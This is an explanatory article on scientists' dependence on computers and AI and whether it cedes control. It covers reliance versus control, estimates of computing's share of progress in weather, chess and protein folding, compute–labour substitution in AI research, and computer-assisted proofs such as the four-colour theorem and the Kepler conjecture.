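# Scientific dependence on computers and AI, and whether it hands over control

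## What it means to depend on a tool and what it means to control it

Scientists use computers to collect data, calculate, simulate systems they cannot experiment on, and increasingly to choose between hypotheses, write programs and construct arguments. Much of this work cannot be done by hand. People have long disputed whether scientists who depend on machines in this way also hand over control of their science to the machines or to the companies that own them.

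The dispute mixes the question of whether scientists could do without the tool with the question of who decides what it is for, who checks its output, and who can switch it off. Answering the first does not settle the second, since an astronomer may be unable to work without a telescope and still decide every night where to point it. The terms reliance, dependence, delegation and control help to keep the two questions apart.

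### One regression, four situations

Suppose a medical researcher wants to know whether a drug shortens recovery. She has records of recovery time in days, dose, age, weight and other measurements for several hundred patients. A regression is a calculation that fits an equation to these records to estimate how recovery time changes with dose when the other measurements stay the same. In the most common version, the equation's coefficients are the numbers that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual recovery times. In matrix form they are $b = (X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y$, where $X$ contains the patients' doses and other measurements and $y$ contains their recovery times.

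A researcher who loads patient data into a statistics program and reads off the answer shows *reliance*, which means using a tool for a task. She does not necessarily need the program, because with two measurements per patient she could do the sums on paper in a few days.

If she has forty measurements per patient and has also forgotten the method, she *depends* on the software, because she can no longer stop using it without losing the result or having great difficulty getting it. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) separates strong dependence, where a person needs the other party, from weak dependence, where relying on the other party is merely the better option. The word "dependence" is best kept for the strong kind and for weak cases where the alternative is very difficult. What counts as very difficult is a matter of judgement, so dependence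 comes in degrees.

So far she has made every choice herself, including which measurements belong in the equation, and the program has only done arithmetic. Next she asks the program to pick the measurements. Forty candidates allow $2^{40}$ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and the program uses some rule to search them for one that predicts well. Letting a machine make a choice that she would otherwise make is *delegation*. The word applies literally here. Biccheri, Borgo and Ferrario point out in *On the Relation of Instrumental Dependence* that one form of delegation doesn't require the other side to agree to it or even be aware of it, so it extends to artefacts.

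She can delegate and still keep control. She can hold back a third of the patients, test the chosen equation on them, and reject it if it predicts badly. She can also be suspicious of an equation in which the frailest patients heal fastest. In the last situation, she has no held-back data and no expectations of her own, and she does not know that such a search makes the usual significance figures look stronger than they should. She has lost control over the answer because she cannot tell when to reject it.

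Researchers who study how people use AI call the resulting mistakes overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the common definition, which is adopting a wrong output or delegating when one should not. But the researcher has a problem even when the program is right, because she would have accepted a wrong output too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes why this is hard to measure. The traditional method counts how often people follow correct advice and refuse incorrect advice, so it cannot distinguish people who recognize good advice from those whose own opinion happened to match the machine's. A newer method tests whether people who start with a wrong answer change it when the machine offers the right one.

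None of the four situations implies the next, and the last can occur without the second. For example, a researcher who can do every calculation by hand doesn't depend on an automatic search program, but he may still have lost control of its results because he can't tell when they are misleading.

### Setting the goal, checking the result, stopping the tool

Controlling a tool means being able to set the goal, check the result, and stop or replace the tool. People can lose one of these abilities and keep the others.

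Biccheri and colleagues find that definitions of autonomy share two requirements: agents set their own goals, and they can reach those goals on their own. Someone who depends on a tool has, by definition, given up the second. They may still set their own goals, as the astronomer does, but they can also gradually stop doing so without anyone overruling them. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) describes a case from cancer genomics. Molecular biologists have traditionally wanted mechanisms, meaning accounts of which parts of a cell act on which. The best-performing computer models in the field are too large for anyone to turn into a mechanism, but they are good at sorting tumours into molecular types. Biologists who adopt the models therefore end up pursuing classification, and it is hard to tell from outside whether they changed their minds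 or settled for what the tool could do.

Ratti proposes two conditions for checking. A community must be able to establish that a procedure meets its standards (he calls this tracking), and at least one scientist must be able to explain, in the terms of the discipline, how the outcome came about (tracing). His example is the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory method for copying DNA, in which each step has benchmarks and a biologist can account for the final product. Both conditions can be met to different degrees, and tracking also depends on the goal. Nobody can check the large cancer model as an explanation, but researchers can check it as a classifier by comparing its groups of tumours with clinical and laboratory measurements.

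Ed Finn tells a similar story in *Algorithm of the Enlightenment*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A biologist gave data on single-celled organisms to two Cornell researchers whose software searched for equations. The software produced an equation that predicted what the cells would do next, and everyone agreed that it worked, although nobody understood what it meant.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, observes that several AI coding programs ask the user to approve or deny a command that the user has no realistic way of assessing in the time available. A person who understands nothing can satisfy this procedure, so approval does not show that anyone has checked the command. Lumbroso proposes that every consequential choice be recorded with the condition under which it would have gone the other way. For example, a reviewer cannot test "I kept the newer version",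 but can test "I kept the newer version because the older one refers to a component we have removed" by looking for the component.

Lumbroso also reports having AI systems build a whole mobile application without reading the programming language. He could verify that each function he had asked for worked. He could read and dispute the reasons for the technical choices, but only someone else could have verified them. He offers this as an illustration, without a comparison case, so it is evidence that such partial checking is possible, but not that it is dependable.

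Dependence directly affects a person's ability to stop using a tool. *Trust and control* (Castelfranchi and Falcone) distinguishes control that prevents mistakes from control that limits the damage after one. The second kind is of little use to someone who depends on the tool too much to interrupt the work. A dependent researcher may have the recognised right to stop (what economists call formal authority) but be unable to use it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about skill, that a person may remain formally "in the loop" while their practical capacity to supervise changes over the years. The paper uses "governable dependence" to mean dependence that is visible, suited to the person's role, and compatible with keeping whatever abilities that role still requires. It does not conclude that people should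 avoid dependence.

### Who depends, and on whom

The researcher who has forgotten how to do a regression can ask a statistician. Her dependence does little harm to medicine as long as somebody in the field can check the work and somebody asks them to. Ratti takes his two conditions from a theory of human control over weapons, which requires only some of the people involved to meet them. By that standard, the scientific community can stay in control even if most scientists don't understand most of their tools.

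A community depends on a tool when none of its members could practically get the same result without it. *Computers can help us to do science* gives an example from Stevance's own work on exploding stars. The ATLAS survey photographs the sky every night, and astronomers look for new points of light by comparing each image with an older one. Stevance can make any single comparison by eye, but making all the comparisons for one night would take her a year, and the explosions fade within days or weeks. Keeping pace would take about 365 astronomers doing nothing else. The survey therefore depends on computers even though astronomers still have the skill to make the comparisons themselves.

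The number of alternatives also affects how much a person depends on a tool. *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* (2022) distinguishes needing any one of several providers from needing all of them at once. A field with three interchangeable programs can lose one and carry on, but it is still exposed to faults that the programs share. Finn recounts that in 2016, researchers from Sweden and the United Kingdom found errors in three leading programs for analysing brain scans.

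Dependence on a machine also differs from dependence on its supplier, the company or body that owns the tool and decides who may use it. If the supplier disappears, a program stored on a laboratory's own computer will usually keep running, but a service rented over the internet will not. Stevance asks what would happen if the company behind an AI research assistant multiplied its price, withdrew the version she had been using, or folded. She reckons she could lose "days, weeks, even years" of research, and this could happen without the machine malfunctioning.

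The difference matters in political philosophy, where many writers hold that only agents can dominate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent in this sense must be able to act intentionally on its beliefs and desires. The people who run a company have beliefs and desires, but a statistics package does not.

### The machines in question

The tools differ in how much they leave for people to check. A *simulation* is a program that calculates step by step how a system would behave under given equations. A weather model, for instance, divides the sky into cubes, perhaps a kilometre across, and calculates how conditions in each one change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, simulations are among the most widely used instruments in science, if they count as instruments.

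People write the equations for a simulation, but for a *machine-learning model* they supply examples that pair inputs with the outputs they want. A training procedure then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model reproduces the pairs. The model may work well even if people have little insight into how it works, which philosophers call epistemic opacity. A *language model* is a machine-learning model trained on text to predict what comes next. People use it to answer questions, summarise papers and write code. An *AI agent* is a system, now usually built around a language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by itself using software and other tools. The term does not imply that the system is an agent in the philosophers' sense.

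A *proof checker*, such as Lean, is a program that confirms each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language. Mathematicians still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended.

### Two opposed answers

Those who see no threat argue that this dependence is nothing new. *Foundation models for research* (Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven, 2025) remarks that science would be impossible without trust among experts and reliance on instruments, and Finn calls intellectual outsourcing "a central function of civilization". They can also argue that an instrument adds to what scientists can do without taking anything away. If computers vanished tomorrow, astronomers would miss most of the explosions they missed before computers arrived. On this view, astronomers depend on computers only because computers let them do more, and they still make every decision they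 made before.

The opposite answer is that a tool scientists cannot refuse already controls what they do. This view has roots in Roman political thought. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, notes that the Romans used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will, and that they saw this dependency as the prime example of losing civic standing. A slave with a kind master was still dependent on that master's will. Pettit's subject is relations between people, so the argument applies to science most easily through the companies that supply the tools. A laboratory that cannot work without a company's model has to plan around what the company might do, even if the company never does it.

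The two sides disagree about where refusing a tool would leave a scientist. On the first view, she returns to the position she held before the tool existed. That is plausible soon after a tool arrives, but less so if students stop learning the older method and journals come to expect precision that only the new one gives, because refusing then leaves her worse off than her predecessors. Some also doubt whether AI should be classed as an instrument. Duede argues that belief in the reliability of deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind most current AI, reduces neither to belief in instruments nor to belief in experts. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, adds that collaborative science is widely thought to need trust between people who can answer for their actions, and that opaque AI does not obviously fit this arrangement.

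No single kind of evidence can decide between these answers. Measurements can show how closely a field's progress has followed its computing power, but not who chose the problems. Case histories can establish that a particular result could not have been reached by hand, but historians tend to pick striking results, and ordinary work may look different. Publication records show use, which is only reliance. Surveys collect what researchers believe they need, but *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks* warns that such beliefs can be mistaken, since people sometimes rely on others for things they could do themselves. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues caution that when performance falls after an experimenter takes a tool away, the fall may mean only that something useful is missing. To learn whether use has changed the users, one must compare them with people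 who have a different history, and those people may only have used AI in another way. Measuring skill loss, in the narrower sense used here, requires a comparison group that never used the tool, because skill loss is the gap that remains between that group and the tool's users once the tool is gone. Recent events, such as a supplier cutting off access, show most directly who can stop what, but they are few, and they don't reveal power that nobody has yet exercised. Economic models show who would end up deciding under stated assumptions about information and incentives, but those assumptions may not fit a laboratory. What should count as losing control is a philosophical question that data cannot answer.

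## Measurements of how much scientific progress comes from computing power

Researchers can estimate how much progress comes from computers by treating computing power as an input, like labour or laboratory equipment, and measuring how results change as people use more of it. Thompson, Ge and Manso did this in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) for chess programs, Go programs, weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding (predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape). They concluded that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these areas. Only weather forecasting and protein folding are sciences in the usual sense. The paper includes the two games because computer scientists have put so much effort into them, and oil exploration because companies use computers to map underground rock from seismic waves.

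### A production function with computers in it

A production function is an equation that relates the ingredients of an activity to its output. The standard version has labour and capital, and Thompson and colleagues add computing as a separate ingredient:

$$Y = A\,L^{\alpha}K^{\beta}\,IT^{\gamma}$$

$Y$ is output, such as the strength of a chess program. $L$ is labour, $K$ is capital other than computers, $IT$ is computing power, and $A$ is everything else, including better methods. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. With $\gamma = 0.05$, roughly the value for chess and Go, a tenfold increase in computing power multiplies output by $10^{0.05}$, a gain of 12%. The estimates of $\gamma$ range from 0.02 for weather forecasts a week ahead to 0.11 for oil drilling. Thompson and colleagues measure computing power in operations rather than dollars because a dollar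 buys far more computing each year.

They did not estimate $\alpha$ or $\beta$. They left labour and other capital in the residual, the part of the variation that computing doesn't explain, because both had changed so little compared with computing. Their example is the staff of the US weather agency NOAA, which fell from nearly 13,000 in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015.

The main results come from a simpler equation, in which performance depends on the logarithm of computing power:

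$$\text{performance} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{computing power})$$

Here $b$ is the gain from ten times the computing. The last column of the table belongs to a stricter test, explained further down.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Variation explained, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% | 24% |
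| Oil exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 18% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 37% |
| Weather, 4–7 days ahead | 18–22 | 0.30–0.36°F less error | 73–92% | 0.4–8% |

A share of 88% means that a straight line fitted to the data accounts for 88% of the variation in playing strength, measured in squared differences from the average.

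The quality of the data varies a lot. For weather, NOAA supplied decades of records on its supercomputers and its errors in predicting daily maximum and minimum temperatures. For protein folding, Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and found usable figures for computing power in five, two of them on versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold. They had planned to study four oil companies but used only BP, because two had too few data points and they distrusted Chevron's records, which often jumped between 0% and 100% success from one year to the next. The 85% for BP is a share of what remains after they removed the time trend, which they did because drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites.

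### Why exponential growth bought linear gains

Because performance depends on the logarithm of computing power, each tenfold increase gives the same improvement. Going from 10 computers to 100 helps as much as going from 1 to 10, although it takes ten times as many new machines.

A chess program needs rapidly increasing amounts of computing to look further ahead, because it works through possible moves and replies. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and six turns ahead a million. Weather models have a similar problem, because halving the width of their boxes of air takes about eight times the computing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) used boxes 210 km wide in 1979 and 9 km wide in 2016. By the eightfold rule, this refinement alone multiplied the work by about 12,700.

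The fields kept improving at a steady pace because their computing power grew exponentially, which makes its logarithm rise in a straight line. NOAA's computing power grew by 48.2% a year, so a tenfold increase took

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 1.482} \approx 5.9 \text{ years}$$

and cut the error of a three-day forecast by about 0.33°F. Removing one full degree of error takes three such steps, which means about 1,000 times the computing and 18 years. (One of the paper's tables gives the growth as 51.3% a year, which would shorten this to 17 years.)

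Between 1972 and 2017 there was time for 7.7 tenfold increases in computing power, so the equation predicts that the error fell by about 2.5°F. It actually fell by 2.8°F, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. The match is close, but it doesn't independently confirm the equation, because the figure of 0.33°F per tenfold increase comes from the same forecasts.

Steady progress that relies on ever more computing is affordable only while computing keeps getting cheaper. Moore's Law is the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. Thompson and colleagues worry that if it ends, costs will rise as fast as the amount of computing used, and progress will slow in many fields.

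Climate models show a similar pattern. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, compared the output of 159 models from five generations with observations. Average error fell by 13.5% for every doubling of estimated computing, so halving the error of the most recent generation would take about 28 times its computing. The improvement varied widely between variables. Over the three decades since the first generation, the error in sea-level pressure has fallen by more than two thirds, but the error in rainfall, which matters a great deal to people planning for climate change, has fallen by only 7%.

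### Whether the computers caused the progress

Two quantities that both rise for fifty years will correlate even if neither affects the other. In the weather data, the calendar year accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power. A regression can therefore hardly separate the effect of computing from the effect of anything else that improved steadily over the same decades, such as satellites or the understanding of clouds.

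Thompson and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing changes in computing power with changes in performance. If computing drives progress, performance should jump most when computing does. The results, in the last column of the table, are much weaker. For chess, the share explained by computing falls from 88% to 3%. For weather, the effect is statistically significant only for the three-day forecast. The share stays high for protein folding, but that test has only four data points. They point out that the test is harsh because it counts only immediate benefits, and programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine. Still, the large shares in the original regressions depend heavily on computing and performance both trending upward.

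Better algorithms are the most obvious rival explanation. The paper cites an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 processor, several years before IBM's Deep Blue reached that level with a supercomputer. This implies that better programming contributed a lot, yet the regression leaves only 12% for everything other than computing. Because programs and machines improved together, the regression attributes the gains from both to computing.

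The group behind Rosetta@home, a protein-folding project that uses tens of thousands of computers around the world, kept the program fixed and changed only the amount of computing. The paper's text reports gains of 3% to 8% for each tenfold increase in computing, but its table has coefficients of 0.003 to 0.008 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1. If the table is right, each tenfold increase gained less than one point out of 100, while the comparison between programs showed a difference of 6.7 points. Most of the difference between programs would then be due to better methods, although some of those methods may only work on big machines.

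Thompson and colleagues base their claim of causality mainly on experiments by engineers in each field. For example, if a forecast has to be ready in one hour, NOAA can let its current computer run for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve the forecast. The results form part of the case for funding a new machine. When planning its hardware, the Deep Blue team similarly estimated that ten times the speed would add 200 rating points, close to the 242 in the regression. Thompson and colleagues also argue that the owners of these systems would be unlikely to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them if they had doubted the benefit.

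The experiments are good evidence that more computing improves results. The spending is weaker evidence, since buyers can be wrong. Neither supports a particular share such as 88%, because calculating one would require knowing what the same people would have achieved with slower machines. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this by crediting computing "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". Colfescu and colleagues say more explicitly that their 13.5% for climate models is the joint return on computing and scientific development, which they could not separate.

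### Forecasts that need much less computing to run

The weather data in Thompson and colleagues end in 2017, when forecasting meant solving the equations of physics on a supercomputer. Since about 2022, machine-learning models have offered an alternative. They learn how the atmosphere changes from decades of past weather, and can then produce a forecast in minutes. ECMWF put its model, AIFS, into operational service alongside its physics-based system on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). NOAA followed in December with AIGFS. A 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes and uses 0.3% of the computing that NOAA's physics-based model needs, insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports.

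Under the old relationship between computing power and accuracy, using 0.3% as much computing power should have made temperature forecasts about 0.8°F worse. Instead, the new model predicts many large-scale features of the weather better than the old one. Colfescu and colleagues compared several models' five-day forecasts of the pressure pattern in the middle of the atmosphere. The squared error of the best model, GenCast, was about 10% of the error from always predicting the average for the time of year. For ECMWF's physics-based forecast, it was about 14%. A new method can therefore suddenly reduce the computing power needed for a given accuracy.

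These savings are real, but the usual figures exaggerate them. NOAA expects its AI programs to need 91% to 99% less computing than traditional models, but CBS News reports that this leaves out training. Colfescu and colleagues found no published measurements of the energy machine-learned models use to make a forecast, so they estimated it from running times and hardware. A five-day forecast by Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes roughly 0.0011 kilowatt-hours. Four of these a day add up to under 2 kilowatt-hours a year, while training the model took about 2,900. They also cite an estimate that, with training included, machine-learned models use between 21 and 1,273 times less energy over a year than a physics-based one. Forecasters may also use up the savings, since, as *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) notes, they can produce many more forecasts with the same amount of computing and get a better idea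 of the range of possible outcomes.

The machine-learned models also depend on the supercomputers they appear to replace. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. Researchers produced ERA5 by combining historical observations with an earlier version of ECMWF's physics-based model to fill in what nobody had measured (*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, 2026). To make AIGFS, NOAA took GraphCast and trained it further on ERA5, more ECMWF data, and the output of NOAA's own physics-based system (NOAA, 2025). *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026) quotes a meteorologist at an AI weather company as saying that because of ERA5 "the AI modeling is not a closed loop".

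A forecast also needs a starting point, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. According to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), this commonly comes from the physics-based systems too. AI systems can now produce these estimates, but many were trained to imitate ERA5. If the weather agencies switched off their physics-based models, forecasters who had saved a copy of ERA5 would still have it, but many would lose their daily starting point.

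Some researchers are trying to remove this dependence. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) cites several systems, such as GraphDOP, that learn directly from observations and start their forecasts from them. Other researchers combine machine learning with physics-based models. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), a machine-learned forecast steers the large-scale patterns in a physics-based model. NOAA also runs a set of forecasts that combines both kinds of model, and in initial tests that set consistently beat either kind alone.

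### From a share of progress to a measure of dependence

Even if it were certain that computing caused 94% of the improvement in three-day forecasts, we would not know from that figure how much forecasters depend on computers. The figure describes change over a period, while dependence concerns what would happen if the computers went away. If a laboratory has used the same computers for ten years, none of its progress in that time came from growth in computing, but it may be unable to work for a day without them. Conversely, computing explains most of the progress of chess programs, but people can still play chess without computers.

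What matters for dependence is whether something else could take the place of the computers. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written $\sigma$, which measures how easily one ingredient can replace another. A common production function with computing $C$ and labour $L$, here with equal weights, is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

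When $\sigma$ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so more of one can make up for less of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

Imagine a laboratory with 10 researchers and 10 computers that produces 100 results a year. It then loses nine of the computers.

| $\sigma$ | Results a year with the same staff | Researchers needed to get back to 100 |
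|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 28 |
| 1 | 32 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 24 | impossible; the limit is 50 results |
| 0.5 | 18 | impossible; the limit is 20 results |

With $\sigma = 2$, the laboratory could give up all its computers and manage with 40 researchers. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 instead, the laboratory depends on computers in the strict sense, because no number of researchers could make up for the lost machines.

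Even if the elasticity is high, science may still depend on computers, because replacing a computer can take too many people. The astronomers who compare images of the night sky could replace their program with about 365 people. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that even the earliest numerical weather forecasts would have taken 204,800 people to calculate by hand. People could in principle substitute for the computer, since they can do the arithmetic, but no weather service could afford to hire that many.

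The equation that Thompson and colleagues started from cannot show whether people could replace computers, because its form fixes $\sigma$ at 1. They could not check whether that value is right because they left labour in the residual. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also starts by assuming that $\sigma$ is 1 between computing and scientists, but then tests how its results depend on that assumption.

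### Estimates for AI research

Most recent work on this elasticity concerns AI research, because of a dispute about whether AI could improve itself faster and faster. If AI systems took over the thinking in AI research, this might happen unless a shortage of computing power for experiments stopped it. Whether such a shortage would stop it depends on $\sigma$. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the research group Epoch as saying it knows of no good estimate for AI research. Epoch instead used 0.7, a figure for labour and capital in US manufacturing (the third row of the table above). There is no obvious reason why manufacturing should be a good guide to AI research.

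Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a direct estimate from the choices of AI companies. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company has a reason to buy more computing per employee, and how far it goes reveals the elasticity:

$$\ln\frac{C}{L} = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of computing}}$$

If wages double relative to the price of computing, a company with $\sigma = 2$ will use four times as much computing per employee, while one with $\sigma = 0.5$ will use only 1.4 times as much. Whitfill and Wu's data cover 27 combinations of company and year, drawn from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

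Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two ways of measuring computing. With the ordinary measure, $\sigma$ was 2.58, which makes computing and researchers strong substitutes. But AI models have grown, so an experiment on a model near the state of the art now needs much more computing than it used to. When they instead counted the number of such experiments a company could afford, $\sigma$ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while a single large experiment became more expensive.

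Neither number is reliable. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research spending on computing in 2024 was a third of its training spending, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is the ingredient the second estimate is about. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio did change. The first estimate falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards is used, and to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when the price of computing is calculated differently.

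Later papers have not settled the question. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 was used for experiments and 10% for final training runs. This is hard to reconcile with the ratio of one to three, though the two sources may define research and training differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes an elasticity below 1, but this is the elasticity between research tasks, and the paper does not estimate it.

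Even a good estimate from past data might not hold in the future. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists ways researchers might get by with less computing, such as drawing better conclusions from small experiments or pursuing approaches that need less. Machine-learned weather forecasting shows that a field can do this, at least for part of its work. But past estimates of how much research effort improves AI software come from years when computing grew very quickly, and some of the software improvements from those years may work well only on large machines.

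Better estimates would need figures that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish their spending on experiments and the number of researchers they employ, counted separately from engineers. They also ask how much computing the companies use to run AI models that help with research, because they found no data on this.

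## Discoveries that could not have been made without computers

The history of a single discovery can sometimes show whether it needed a computer, which is not possible from figures for decades of gradual progress. Two famous mathematical proofs rest on more cases than people could work through by hand, and AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of far more proteins than laboratories could measure. In 2026, AI systems began to produce complete proofs of open problems. The work that people still did themselves differed from case to case, as did the way other researchers came to accept the results.

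### The four-colour theorem

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof in 1976 and published it the next year as *Every Planar Map Is Four Colorable*.

The strategy starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and taking the one with the fewest countries. If a country on this map has only three neighbours, removing it leaves a smaller map, for which four colours are enough. The three neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for the missing country, so the original map didn't need five colours after all. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't contain a country with three neighbours. Mathematicians call an arrangement they can rule out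 in this way *reducible*.

They also need a list of arrangements that every map must contain. If exactly three countries meet at every corner (the hardest case), and $d$ is the number of neighbours a country has, then a formula of Euler's implies that

$$\sum (6-d) = 12$$

where the sum runs over all the countries. Since the total is positive, at least one country has five neighbours or fewer. If that country were always reducible, the theorem would follow. Alfred Kempe thought he had shown this in 1879, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in the five-neighbour case eleven years later.

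Instead of the country with five neighbours, Appel and Haken used a long list of larger clusters of countries. They treated $6-d$, where $d$ is a country's number of neighbours, as an electric charge on that country, and wrote rules for moving charge between neighbours. The total charge is positive and moving it doesn't change the total, so some country must end up with a positive charge. They chose the rules so that every such country has one of the listed clusters nearby.

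The computer had to show that each of the 1,834 clusters was reducible. Each cluster is surrounded by a ring of up to 14 countries, and a ring of 14 has 199,291 colourings, even when colourings that differ only by exchanging colours are counted as one. In the basic version of the test, the program checked whether every colouring of the ring could be extended into the cluster, if necessary after swapping two colours along a chain of countries outside the cluster. The work took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

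Appel and Haken chose the strategy and the rules for their proof of the four color theorem, with some help from a computer program. They later recalled that the program, which they had used to develop the list of configurations to check, began to combine the tricks they had given it in ways cleverer than anything they would have tried.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. Nobody could do this for the computer's part of the four-color proof. He imagined Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon and come to accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. He argued that trusting a computer has the same logical form, although people have better reasons to trust computers. He concluded that mathematicians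 now knew a theorem partly by experiment. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that it can be a proof whether or not they can survey it.

Mathematicians also had practical doubts, only partly about the computer. Others could repeat the computer's part with their own programs. The argument that every map contains one of the clusters was meant to be checked by hand, but it filled more than 400 pages of microfiche. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof in the 1990s, but gave up and produced their own, with 633 clusters. They wrote in 1997 that, as far as they knew, nobody had fully verified the hand-checkable part of the original.

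Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research settled these doubts in 2005. He wrote out a similar proof in full for the proof checker Coq, including a proof that the program for testing the clusters works correctly. People still can't check the whole proof by hand, but they no longer have to trust a program written specially for this theorem. They can rely instead on Coq, which checked every step and which mathematicians use for many other things.

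### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that nobody can pack equal spheres more densely than a greengrocer stacks oranges. The stack fills $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of the space, or about 74%. László Fejes Tóth showed in 1953 how to reduce the problem to a finite calculation, which was much too long to do by hand.

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of Kepler's conjecture that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the one Kepler described. His student Samuel Ferguson worked with him on part of it. Hales designed a function that scores each local arrangement of spheres, so that a denser packing would need an arrangement with an impossible score. His computer programs had to bound the scores of about 5,000 arrangements, which meant solving around 100,000 linear programs (problems that maximize a quantity under many linear constraints). The proof consisted of 250 pages of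 text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After four years, the referees reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. They knew what to check, but there was too much of it. The editor, Robert MacPherson, told Hales that the referees could not certify the proof and never would, because they had run out of energy. The journal published it anyway in 2005.

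By then Hales had started the Flyspeck project to verify the entire proof with a proof checker. The project ran from 2003 to 2014, and checking the nonlinear inequalities alone took about 5,000 hours of processor time. The work also revealed mistakes in the original proof, none of which invalidated it, and Hales and several colleagues listed and corrected them in 2010. The published account, *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017), has 22 authors.

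Mathematicians needed a second computer calculation to trust the first. This made them more dependent on computers, but it also gave them more control over the result, because they could now detect mistakes that twelve experts could not rule out.

### What a proof checker establishes

The core of a proof checker, called its kernel, contains the rules of logic and accepts only steps that obey them. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in the file, no matter who wrote the proof or how. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who uses the proof checker Lean, said in the 2024 interview *AI Will Become Mathematicians' "Co-Pilot"* that he can work with many people he has never met because Lean checks what they contribute.

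The kernel could contain a mistake, but it is short enough for specialists to read, and a second checker can check the same proof. Readers also have to check that the author hasn't added an axiom that assumes what the proof is supposed to show. This is quick, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem uses.

It is harder to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means. If someone formalises the four-colour theorem but forgets to require that neighbouring countries have different colours, painting every country red counts as a valid colouring. The checker will then accept a one-line proof that is correct but does not prove the intended theorem.

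A person has to read the statement to find such a mistake. In Flyspeck this is manageable. Put into ordinary notation, the formal statement is that for every packing $V$ there is a number $c$ such that, for every $r \geq 1$,

$$\text{number of centres within distance } r \;\leq\; \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

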